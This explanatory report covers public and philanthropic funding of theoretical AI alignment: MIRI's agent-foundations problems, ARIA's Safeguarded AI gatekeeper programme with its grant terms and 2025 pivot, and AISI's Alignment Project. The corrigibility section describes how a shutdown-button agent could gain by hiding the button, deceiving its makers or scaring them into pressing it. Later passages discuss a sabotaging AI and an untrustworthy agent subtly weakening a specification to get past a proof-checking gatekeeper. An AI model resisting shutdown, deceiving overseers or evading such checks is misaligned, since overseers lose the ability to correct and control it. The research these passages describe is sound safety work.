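# Government funding for theoretical AI alignment: ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and the UK Alignment Project

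## The problems of agency theory and who paid for them before 2023

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Agent foundations, one of its older branches, is the search for a mathematical theory of agents that reason, choose and pursue goals inside the world they are part of. It began largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is part of theoretical alignment, which mainly produces definitions, theorems and arguments rather than experiments on models. Private donors funded almost all work on agent foundations until 2023. Two British public bodies, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), have since begun to fund alignment theory, though not necessarily work on the problems MIRI started with.

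MIRI published its agenda in December 2014 with six supporting papers, and in July 2016 added a note to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announcing the name "Agent Foundations". The agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), explains its aim by comparison with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player in terms of game trees and backtracking. Nobody can build the full tree, but Shannon's description made clear what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence before anyone built it.

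They chose problems that were tractable, studied by few others, specifically relevant to alignment, and unsafe to hand over to AI systems. They excluded program verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, because an active community already worked on it. Verification later became a central part of ARIA's programme.

### The open problems

Standard theories of rational choice place the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and never appears in the game. The clearest example is AIXI, a formal model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of the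 worlds it considers. A real agent is smaller than its world and made of the same material, and other things in that world can copy, predict or alter it. Most of the foundational problems of agency come from this difference between real agents and the ones in standard theories.

The first problem is in decision theory. An embedded agent's choice is itself a fact about its world, so a theory of good choices has to explain what would have happened if the agent had taken an action it never takes. In the five-and-ten problem, a program whose only goal is money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5. The reason is Löb's theorem, by which, if you can prove that a proof of P would make P true, you can prove P. Here P is the statement "if the program takes the $5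 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". A proof of P would lead the program to take the $5, which would make the first half of P true. The second half would also be true, because the program would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false premise counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof of P, which the program eventually finds.

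The problem of embedded world-models is how an agent can represent a world too big to fit inside it. Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of possible worlds and shifts weight among them as evidence comes in, and many of its guarantees require the true world to be on the list. If it isn't, Demski and Garrabrant point out, the weights can oscillate forever and estimates can be arbitrarily bad. The problem is harder still when the agent has to include itself in its model. If the builders of an unfinished road will see your map of its final route and build so as to prove it wrong, no map can be accurate.

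Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd decimal digit of π. You may know exactly how to compute it and still have no idea whether it is a 7. Probability theory does not allow this, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

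Their partial solution treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Prices count as reasonable if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently makes unlimited profit from them at limited risk. Such prices settle near 10 cents for "the nth digit is a 7" when n is large and no efficient shortcut exists. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithm wastes resources, makes no decisions, and has guarantees only in the long run.

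Robust delegation concerns handing one's goals to something more capable than oneself, whether a successor or a later version of the same agent. Demski and Garrabrant put the reader in the AI's position, trying to help a toddler. The toddler may be too confused to have coherent goals, may want things that make no sense given how the world works, and may seem to want almost anything if you phrase the question right. The weaker party also needs grounds for trusting the stronger one. In formal logic, a system becomes inconsistent if it accepts the natural argument that its successor's reasoning is sound because the successor reasons as it does and its own reasoning is sound. Soares and Fallenstein call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

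A special case of delegation, corrigibility, has drawn a literature of its own. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem to an agent with a shutdown button and set five conditions:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
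- It has no incentive to cause the pressing.
- It builds only successors that also obey the button.
- Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

The obvious approach, rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, can give it a reason to prevent or cause the press. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 points to the agent. If shutting down is worth 2, the agent gains by hiding the button or deceiving its makers, and if shutting down is worth 20, it gains by frightening them into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues proved a general version of both results. Making the two values equal removes both incentives in the simplest model, but the researchers could not show that any proposal met all five conditions.

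Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. For example, an agent building a house should not create a sub-agent that cares only about stairs. The problem is harder when such a sub-agent arises by accident, as when a search through many candidate programs selects one that has goals of its own. The standard example is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people, who want many other things. Testing alone cannot rule out the danger. Demski and Garrabrant consider programs that print 1 for a long time and may eventually print 0, where 0 represents a catastrophe. The time you would have to watch a program to be sure, from its output alone, that it will never print 0 grows faster with the program's length than any computable function.

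Another difficulty is that people may state a goal in terms that don't match the agent's model of the world. Soares and Fallenstein call this ontology identification and give the example of an agent that should maximise the amount of diamond. A programmer can define diamond by its atomic structure, but the agent's world-model may be a program with nothing in it labelled "atom". A goal that was once clear may also lose its meaning if the agent later replaces its model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) tests a small example in which an agent wants to stand at the right end of a four-cell corridor, then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc used a computer to search for the translation under which each model best simulates the other. The resulting translation matched the right ends and split the new middle cell about evenly between two of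 the old cells, so the goal kept its meaning. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models.

All of this presupposes that "agent" and "goal" have clear definitions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found that goal-directedness still lacked a good one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), attempted to supply one. It counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that "it is optimising this goal" predicts its behaviour better than chance. For each level of success, they take the most random behaviour that reaches it, then keep whichever of these best predicts what the system does. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, with two directions to choose from, scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the measure reflects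 only how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that coherence theorems are the usual justification for describing a system by a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Proponents argue that an agent that breaks the axioms will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes how much this proves. One axiom requires the agent to rank every pair of options, but the philosopher Sami Petersen has described a rule that lets an agent with gaps in its ranking avoid such trades. Some utility function also fits almost any behaviour, even doing nothing, so the theorems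 alone predict very little.

### Who paid, and MIRI's change of direction

This research was cheap by AI standards. MIRI, the main organisation doing it, spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year on all its activities from 2019 to 2023, according to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024). The money came from individual donors and, increasingly, from Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

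Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its agenda. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), its staff doubted the approach and had difficulty evaluating the technical quality of the work, but they still raised the support to $3.75 million over three years. Good Ventures, the foundation that funded most of these grants, records a further grant in 2019 of $2,652,500 over two years. For 2020, Open Philanthropy lists $7,703,750, while Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists $6,243,750, presumably because another funder supplied the rest. Using the larger figure, the four grants total about $14.6 million.

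Smaller sums went to researchers outside MIRI. The Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported fund that often backs individuals, spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend $3–8 million in 2021 (Long-Term Future Fund, *May 2021*, 2021). A payout report, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), lists $982,469 for 18 grantees, and $675,000 that the fund received from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the second half of 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $2.08 million to 34 grantees (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*). These totals cover everything the fund supported, including work outside alignment theory.

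MIRI's own commitment had weakened well before 2023. According to its January 2024 strategy statement, MIRI (2024), it focused on agent foundations from 2013, then primarily on a new, engineering-heavy set of projects from 2017 to 2020. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the engineering-heavy push had "largely failed". Agent foundations kept some small-scale support through 2021 and 2022. In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of all research, because its leaders thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time, and because politicians and the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously than the leaders expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated these priorities. MIRI had defined the problems of agent foundations, but it was no longer working mainly on them when public money arrived.

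### Two public funders

Parliament created ARIA through a 2022 Act. Its model is DARPA, the US defence research agency, which hires programme managers and gives each wide freedom to choose, steer and stop projects. ARIA calls its equivalent managers Programme Directors, and the people and teams it funds Creators. One of its programmes, Safeguarded AI, aims to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety, and funds theory through Technical Area 1.1 (TA1.1).

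AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. National Technology News' *DSIT launches international coalition for safe AI development* describes it as a research organisation within the department. Its staff test advanced AI models and study their risks, and it also gives grants to outside researchers. The Alignment Project, its largest grant scheme for alignment, combines public money with contributions from companies and foundations. AISI lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the project's backers, and Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) names ARIA among the original partners. The project's advisory board includes the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Yoshua Bengio, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

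Most of MIRI's large grants were general support, which an organisation can spend as it sees fit. Project funding usually comes with more rules and procedures. In an open call, the funder publicly invites project proposals by a closing date and then judges them against stated criteria. A milestone is a result or report that both sides agree in advance will be due on a certain date, and the funder uses it to review the project or to trigger a payment. Payment in arrears means that the funder pays only after the researcher has done the work and reported on it. A researcher working alone may not be able to wait that long for the money, though a university usually can.

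The main events since 2023 are these:

- **January 2023:** ARIA begins work.
- **November 2023:** The British government sets up AISI, under the name AI Safety Institute.
- **2024:** ARIA announces Safeguarded AI, with a budget that Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts at £59 million. By the same outlet's count, Open Philanthropy funds about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects that year.
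- **February 2025:** AISI replaces "Safety" with "Security" in its name.
- **30 July 2025:** AISI launches the Alignment Project with £15 million, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) records.
- **20 February 2026:** Ministers announce at a summit in India that the fund has grown to £27 million, as Security on Screen's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports. OpenAI contributes £5.6 million of it.
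- **August 2026:** Applications are closed. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to run other academic grants.

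## How ARIA commissions, reviews and redirects theory

ARIA designed Safeguarded AI to let people use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. A "gatekeeper" lets the system act on the world only if a proof shows that the chance of harm stays below an agreed limit. The £59 million plan came from David Dalrymple, a software engineer who became the programme's first Programme Director. The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as examples of areas where ARIA planned to demonstrate the gatekeeper. A tender notice, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), compares the guarantees the agency wanted with those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

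### The gatekeeper and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the design into three components. A world model is an explicit mathematical description of the part of reality an AI system will act on. A specification is a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable. A verifier checks that what the AI proposes meets the specification in the world model. In ARIA's version, the AI must supply a proof certificate, a mathematical object that a small trusted program can check.

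People rarely know the exact probabilities of the events they worry about, so ARIA asked for sets of models rather than a single one. It gave its definition of correctness in the call for proposals that opened the theory strand, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024). A system is correct if

P(harm) ≤ ε in every model in the set,

where ε is the level of risk that society has agreed to accept. Suppose an AI-designed controller runs a water plant, and engineers know only that a valve sticks on somewhere between 1% and 3% of days. A backup catches 99 of every 100 failures. The chance of a flood on any given day then lies between 1 and 3 in 10,000. If the limit is 5 in 10,000, the controller passes. If the limit is 2 in 10,000 it fails, even though it would pass on the optimistic figure, because the bound has to hold in every model. The engineers' range of probabilities is a simple credal set, meaning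 a convex set of probability distributions, used when nobody can justify a single one. ("Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members.)

ARIA's *Clarification questions*, its answers to applicants, explains that machine learning searches for certificates and a symbolic program with rigorous rules checks them. The search doesn't need to be reliable, because a faulty certificate fails the check. ARIA accepted the drawback that the AI may never find a proof for an action that is provably safe, in which case the gatekeeper would reject it.

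A certificate's validity doesn't depend on what the AI was trying to achieve. Even if a system bent on sabotage proposes a controller for the water plant, the controller runs only with a valid certificate, which means that it meets the limit in every agreed model. The programme therefore needed a precise language for describing worlds and harms, and rules of proof that connect the two, but not a theory of AI systems' goals or how to change them. People still have to describe the world correctly and decide what counts as harm.

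Dalrymple's largest ambition, which ARIA described in the call, was to combine models of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. A global network of AI systems would use the combined model to keep one another and all other AI systems within the agreed limits.

Most critics doubt that anyone can describe the world well enough for this. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the design only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time studying the threats directly.

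Andrew Dickson (2024) made the same case in detail in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

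Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argued that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would take a simulation of a whole human body, with some 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 the leading effort simulated one deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A simulator would also need accurate starting data. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

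Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist and later its director, argued in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly put a system's temperature below 50 degrees without giving the actual figure. A model is sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. A safety guarantee needs only soundness. The aim is a "sound over-approximation", a model that allows for everything that can happen and perhaps for some things that can't. A participant in an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* added that the model has to predict only the variables that matter to the specification.

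Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, gave a similar answer about DNA in a comment on Ammann's reply. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper on the synthesis machine would refuse all others. He said nobody was proposing to simulate human bodies.

These replies deal with Dickson's demand for exactness, but a harder problem remains. A model that allows every possible outcome is sound, but no action would ever pass under it. The gatekeeper is useful only where a model can rule out enough outcomes to permit worthwhile actions and still be true. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on the same reply, called it "risible" to claim that such models are feasible, and called the whole approach vaporware. Another commenter asked how anyone would build one for human psychology, so that an AI could not exploit the people it talks to. Ammann had not promised success, or a remedy for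 every AI risk, and pointed to existing uses of similar methods in aviation and railways. The approach looks plausible for engineered systems whose parts people understand, but much weaker where harm passes through human minds or living bodies, as it would in the global version.

### The 2024 call for theory

ARIA told applicants that it began with TA1.1, the theory strand, because most of the programme depended on its progress. It wanted one or more languages in which teams of people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications and proof certificates. The end product would be a single definition about as long as a dissertation, which software engineers in another strand, TA1.2, would then implement.

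The language had to cope with many kinds of system, from electrical transmission lines to epidemics to delays in business processes, and with three kinds of uncertainty:

- **Chance:** the model gives each outcome a probability.
- **Nondeterminism:** several things may happen, and nobody can say how likely each is.
- **Partiality:** a process may produce no result at all, for example because it never finishes.

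ARIA suggested credal sets as an elegant starting point for combining the first two. Users also had to be able to build large models from small ones. One model might feed its output into another, or two might describe neighbouring systems that have to agree at their boundary. Changing one component should require only small changes to the proofs. ARIA compared the best possible outcome to the relational model that Edgar Codd published in 1970, the theory behind SQL and most business databases.

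It offered up to £3.5 million in total for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, which works out at an average of roughly £220,000 to £350,000. It set no limit for a single project. Individuals, universities, companies and charities could all apply, from abroad too if their work would benefit Britain. ARIA planned these dates:

- **11 April 2024:** The call opens.
- **28 May 2024:** Proposals are due by noon.
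- **24 June 2024:** ARIA reviews the proposals and invites shortlisted applicants to talk to the Programme Director.
- **10 July 2024:** Applicants learn the result. Those selected have up to eight weeks to agree terms and sign.
- **March 2025:** ARIA decides whether to fund a second phase.
- **September 2025:** The first phase ends, and any second phase begins.
- **September 2026:** The second phase ends.

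ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme TA1.1 Call* (2024) limited proposals to four pages. Applicants had to describe the problem, the risks that might make the project fail, what they planned to achieve in the first 3, 6 and 12 months, and how the project differed from what they would do without ARIA's money. ARIA would pay the full cost. It encouraged people to spend most of their time on the work, and was willing to fund more than 80% of a senior academic's time.

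Applicants to TA1.1 could choose a small problem within it, provided that problem was "plausibly critical", meaning that the best plan for reaching ARIA's overall goal might well require solving it. A complete plan did not have to exist yet. However, ARIA warned that it was unlikely to fund approaches that fitted badly with probabilistic or causal modelling.

Applicants had to state their problem using several formal criteria that could in principle be encoded in a proof assistant such as Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. When an applicant asked how this applied to designing a language, ARIA answered that the criteria were the theorems the applicant hoped to prove, which would be the main result of a paper if all went well. Applicants also had to compare two or three approaches, and ARIA did not want them to promote their own. An ideal answer might take three versions of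 a new idea, show why one was worse than the others, and leave the choice between the other two open, with questions for later research. ARIA suggested giving these comparisons about as much space as the criteria and the new ideas.

So how does a research question become a milestone? ARIA's own example of a success criterion was "if we can prove these 3 properties of a construction, that is a success". Suppose a team asks how to join two world models, each with its own credal set, into one. Its construction is a rule for joining them, and it hopes to prove three things:

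1. **Soundness:** If each model allows for everything its own part of the world can do, the joined model allows for everything the two parts can do together.
2. **Order does not matter:** Joining A to B and then adding C gives the same model as joining B to C and then adding A.
3. **Proofs carry over:** If one certificate limits the chance of harm in the first part to 1 in 1,000, and another limits it in the second part to 2 in 1,000, a checker can combine them into a certificate that the chance of harm in either part is at most 3 in 1,000.

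By month 3 the team might have written the definition and the three statements in Lean and tried them on a pair of toy models. By month 6 it might have proved the first two, and by month 12 the third. Anyone who can run the proof assistant can tell whether the team succeeded. That is unusual in theoretical research, where referees often have to judge whether a paper made progress. The proof assistant can't check whether the three properties were the right ones to prove, which is harder to judge.

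ARIA asked applicants for the date by which they expected to settle their question "if the answer is positive", which allowed for a negative answer. The team might discover in month 5 that the third property is false whenever the two parts affect each other, for example because a flood in one cuts off the power supply in the other. ARIA recognised that a problem might turn out to be badly posed or intractable, and that switching to a different one might then be better. The team would have to discuss any such change with the Programme Director, and probably with the other Creators.

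The Programme Director also had the main say in choosing projects. Technical reviewers from inside and outside ARIA gave their views on each proposal, against these criteria:

- It adds something to the programme that no other project does.
- It differs from work that others are funding or developing.
- Its plan is clear and feasible.
- It deals with ethical and legal risks.
- The team has the skills and really wants to do the work.
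- Where the applicants are based abroad, it benefits the UK.

ARIA did not expect a proposal to be good on every count. It chose projects as a portfolio, so it could reject a strong proposal in favour of a weaker one that filled a gap. The Director had to justify the recommendations internally before the final selection. Afterwards, the Director negotiated activities, milestones and budgets with each successful applicant, and could reshape the project described in the four-page proposal before it began.

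Once work began, Creators sent ARIA short quarterly reports on progress and costs. They also met every quarter to look for ways to fit their ideas together. ARIA planned to run a confidential survey twice a year in which all the programme's Creators would assess one another. It wanted to know whether other Creators were using a team's results, whether the team was using theirs, how well the team collaborated, and whether anyone outside the programme was excited about the team's work.

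ARIA described all this as an attempt to estimate each project's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. A member's Shapley value is the amount it adds on joining a group, averaged over every order in which the members could join. If two projects are worth nothing alone and 10 together, each has a value of 5. Even a brilliant theorem has a value close to zero if nobody else in the programme can use it. The survey therefore rewarded work that helped build the common language, and gave teams a reason to drop ideas that led away from it.

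The first phase was exploratory, but ARIA wanted the second, with an estimated budget of £1.9 million, to concentrate on one coherent solution. Existing Creators would have to submit new proposals and compete with newcomers, and one of them would become lead author of the final definition, due in September 2026. That month, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed some theory projects as closed and others as active, and still described the definition as the "intended output".

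### Grant or contract

ARIA's documents are ambiguous about whether it was buying a service or giving a grant. Its tender notice lists the contract type as "Services" and the estimated value as £2.9 million before VAT (about £3.5 million with VAT at 20%). But in the same notice, ARIA wrote that it expected to use both contracts and grants. In the call, it wrote that it expected theory awards to use its Basic Grant Agreement and that performance figures would not be the main driver of TA1.1.

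ARIA linked the call to a template of the agreement, its *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2023). The template covers research to gain new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view". This seems at odds with a programme meant to put a gatekeeper in charge of AI systems, but a later clause allows the research to add to knowledge that could help solve a recognised problem, as long as nobody has a commercial application in mind. ARIA relies on that condition to comply with subsidy law.

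ARIA pays in arrears. At the end of each instalment period, the recipient submits a claim with evidence of what it has spent. ARIA pays eligible costs within 30 days of approving the claim. Under the standard wording, ARIA must first be satisfied that the recipient carried out the project's activities during the period, but the recipient does not have to have proved anything. The team whose third property turned out to be false could still claim salaries for the months it spent establishing that.

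The agreement lists outputs and a measure for each, and ARIA reviews the recipient's work against them at set intervals. The interval is three months in a later version, ARIA's *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2024). After a review, ARIA can let the project continue, raise or lower the grant, redefine the outputs, demand a plan for improvement, or end the agreement.

The two sides do not have equal power to change the work. Recipients need ARIA's written agreement for any change to the project's activities, and may not unreasonably refuse a change that ARIA asks for. ARIA can end the grant in several ways:

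- **Notice:** Either side can leave at any time, without giving a reason, on 60 days' written notice.
- **Default:** Grounds include failing to start within 30 days, giving misleading information, and failing to improve after agreeing a plan to do so. ARIA can then suspend or reduce payments, end the agreement, or demand back some or all of the money already paid, normally within 30 days. If ARIA thinks the recipient can put the fault right, it must first give the recipient a reasonable chance to do so.
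- **Departures:** If a key researcher leaves, the recipient has 60 days to propose a successor or agree to transfer the grant elsewhere. ARIA can end the agreement if it reasonably rejects the successor or does not approve the transfer.

Recipients own what they produce but must normally publish within 18 months of the project's end. The TA1.1 call also required open licences. Recipients must supply a statement from an independent accountant or auditor every year and keep records for seven years. Mathematicians working alone have to do this without the administrative staff that a university has.

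"Grant" is the more accurate word for these awards, because ARIA reimburses effort rather than buying a specified theorem. But ARIA keeps more control than the word suggests, and a researcher with a year's funding is strictly assured of only 60 days.

### The change of course

ARIA used its freedom to redirect the programme on an award much larger than any for theory. In June 2025 it invited bids for £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to develop the machine-learning side of the gatekeeper. Under the terms in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the full sum would go to one UK non-profit for work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Universities and for-profit companies could not host the work themselves but could set up an affiliated non-profit. Applicants had to write 30 to 50 pages, mostly about governance and security, and show that other funders would contribute at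 least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to prepare full proposals. The deadline was 1 October 2025.

ARIA never chose a winner. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon without it. Around the time applications closed, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that the competition would probably end with no team selected. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called.

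According to Dalrymple, a few people made the decision in two conversations. ARIA's model is designed to allow this, and the reasoning was sound but limited, because the money would have paid for something that commercial laboratories were about to supply. Much of the burden fell on the applicants, who had prepared long proposals and lined up outside funders for a competition that produced no award.

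The money went to the programme's tooling, Technical Area 1, which includes TA1.1. Dalrymple now wanted a broader toolkit that could also verify software and hardware, and make the work of groups of AI agents auditable. The leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires. Dalrymple expected AI companies to want the tools as well. A program may pass a set of tests by exploiting them, but a proof checker accepts it only if it is correct in every case.

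Soon afterwards, ARIA also dropped its plan to fund a second round of applications in physical systems, such as energy networks, which was meant to show companies a safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* stated in 2026 that the plan had assumed developers might keep the riskiest models off the open market, and that the pace of progress had shown this assumption to be false. If anyone can obtain a dangerous model directly, a gatekeeper cannot control what it does. ARIA let existing projects run to their scheduled end and redirected the applications work towards cybersecurity.

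Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as Programme Director. Ammann had helped run the programme since before it began and had earlier founded Principles of Intelligence, an organisation that brings together AI researchers, neuroscientists and physicists to study intelligent behaviour. ARIA announced no changes to the contracts, funding or objectives of Creators in Technical Area 1.

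Ammann set out the programme's new direction in May 2026 in its second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. The aim of the first thesis, published in early 2024, had been to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Ammann judged that timely international agreement had become less likely, and made society's resilience the new aim. AI agents can write software far faster than people can check it, so the programme would help people and AI agents produce software with proofs of correctness. It would start with cybersecurity and later move to physical systems and scientific models. The tooling work was already fully funded, and Ammann expected the programme to finish at the end of 2027.

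The new plan still included theory. Ammann still wanted a reference definition of a common modelling language and compared it to Codd's relational model, though its heaviest users would now be AI agents. The specifications became a little more precise. One of Ammann's examples limits the chance of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. In the water plant, this would distinguish floods the controller causes from those that would have happened anyway.

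The purpose of the theory changed more than its content. In 2024 ARIA wanted a formal language so that the world could set conditions for letting advanced AI act. In 2026 it wanted one mainly so that AI could help build secure systems. This change also weakens the main objection to the programme. For a firewall, much of the "world" in the world model is software, which people can describe exactly. Omohundro had already argued that proofs about the software are enough if attackers can reach a system only through its digital channels. However, in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter encouraging teams to apply, Ammann wrote that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

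The argument for setting aside an AI's goals has also become less clear-cut. Ammann expects AI agents to do much of the modelling and proving without anyone having to trust them blindly. But how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and Ammann listed whether people will still be able to steer the leading models through 2030 as an open question. A proof checker can catch an untrustworthy agent's bad proof but not a specification the agent has subtly weakened, so another strand of the programme studies how people can audit specifications.

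The new cybersecurity call opened in May 2026 (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2026). "Blue teams" would build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a "red team" would attack it. Each blue team could receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million and the red team £2 million to £3 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*. One blue team could receive as much as ARIA had offered for the whole first year of theory work.

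Blue teams work in eight-week sprints, much shorter than the 3, 6 and 12 months of the theory plans. In September ARIA reopened the blue-team track on a rolling basis, with a first cut-off on 31 October and decisions due on 30 November, according to a later notice by Innovate UK Business Connect. In mid-November ARIA had not yet announced the winners of the May call. It expects to fund only a few projects through the rolling call and may make no awards in some rounds.

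## What ARIA's theory projects study

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 theory awards, but TA1.1 ended up with 22 projects. Nearly all concern how to describe systems, combine the descriptions and check proofs about them. Only two are mainly about agents or what agents can learn. The table sorts the projects by title, identifies them by their leaders' surnames and gives the status ARIA listed in August 2026.

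| Subject | Active | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Category theory and systems theory (8) | Bonchi; Capucci; Corfield; Gambino; Myers; Staton | Master and Mihejevs; Zanasi |
| Probabilistic logic and semantics (7) | Hadzihasanovic; Kavvos; Komendantskaya and Atkey; Rajani and Orchard; Sobocinski | Kammar; Yoshida |
| Verification and certificates (5) | Abate; Calinescu; Giacobbe | Gogioso; Silva |
| Theory of agents and abstraction (2) | Rosas | Kosoy |
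| Total (22) | 15 | 7 |

Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine, suits a programme that aims to build large models from small ones. In computer science, semantics gives every expression in a language an exact mathematical meaning. Some projects could fit in more than one group. For example, Pawel Sobocinski's "String Diagrammatic Probabilistic Logic" could also go in the top row.

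Universities lead 16 of the projects. Two independent researchers, one company and three small research organisations lead the other six. On 24 September 2026, ARIA still listed the same seven projects as closed. It gives no reasons, so these projects may have finished on time or ended early.

### Combining chance with ignorance

Credal sets keep random failure apart from ignorance of how often failures happen. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each fails with a probability somewhere between 0.01 and 0.03, however the earlier steps went. If every step fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

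1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

That is about 9.6% when p is 0.01 and 26.3% when p is 0.03. If p varies from step to step within this range, the result is between those two percentages. A gatekeeper could therefore certify the plan against a limit of 30%, but not against a limit of 20%.

Someone who considered every value from 0.01 to 0.03 equally likely would get about 18%, so the plan would meet the 20% limit. That may be a reasonable estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that the plan meets the limit, because the true figure could be 26%.

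The condition "however the earlier steps went" matters too. If engineers know only the overall failure rate of each step, the chance of at least one failure could be anything from 1%, if the failures always happen together, to 30%, if they never do.

A modelling language also has to keep track of the order of events. For example, a lock might open if an attacker correctly calls a coin toss. The lock opens half the time if the attacker calls before the toss, but always opens if the attacker can see the coin first. Both cases involve one fair coin and one free choice, and they differ only in what the attacker knows when choosing.

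Philosophers and statisticians used sets of probabilities long before ARIA did, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) recounts.

### Joining systems without starting the proof again

Amir Pnueli's assume-guarantee reasoning, from 1985, lets engineers connect two parts of a system that they have already proved safe without repeating the work. Each part comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Before connecting two parts, engineers check that one part's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption.

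Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a TA1.1 project, put this method into a very general form. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, start from the Moore machine, a device with an internal state. One rule sets what the machine shows in each state, and another sets how an input changes the state. Now choose which states count as safe, which inputs the machine may assume, and which outputs it guarantees. Capucci and Myers count the machine as certified if two statements hold:

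- From a safe state, any input that meets the assumption leads to another safe state.
- In a safe state, the output meets the guarantee.

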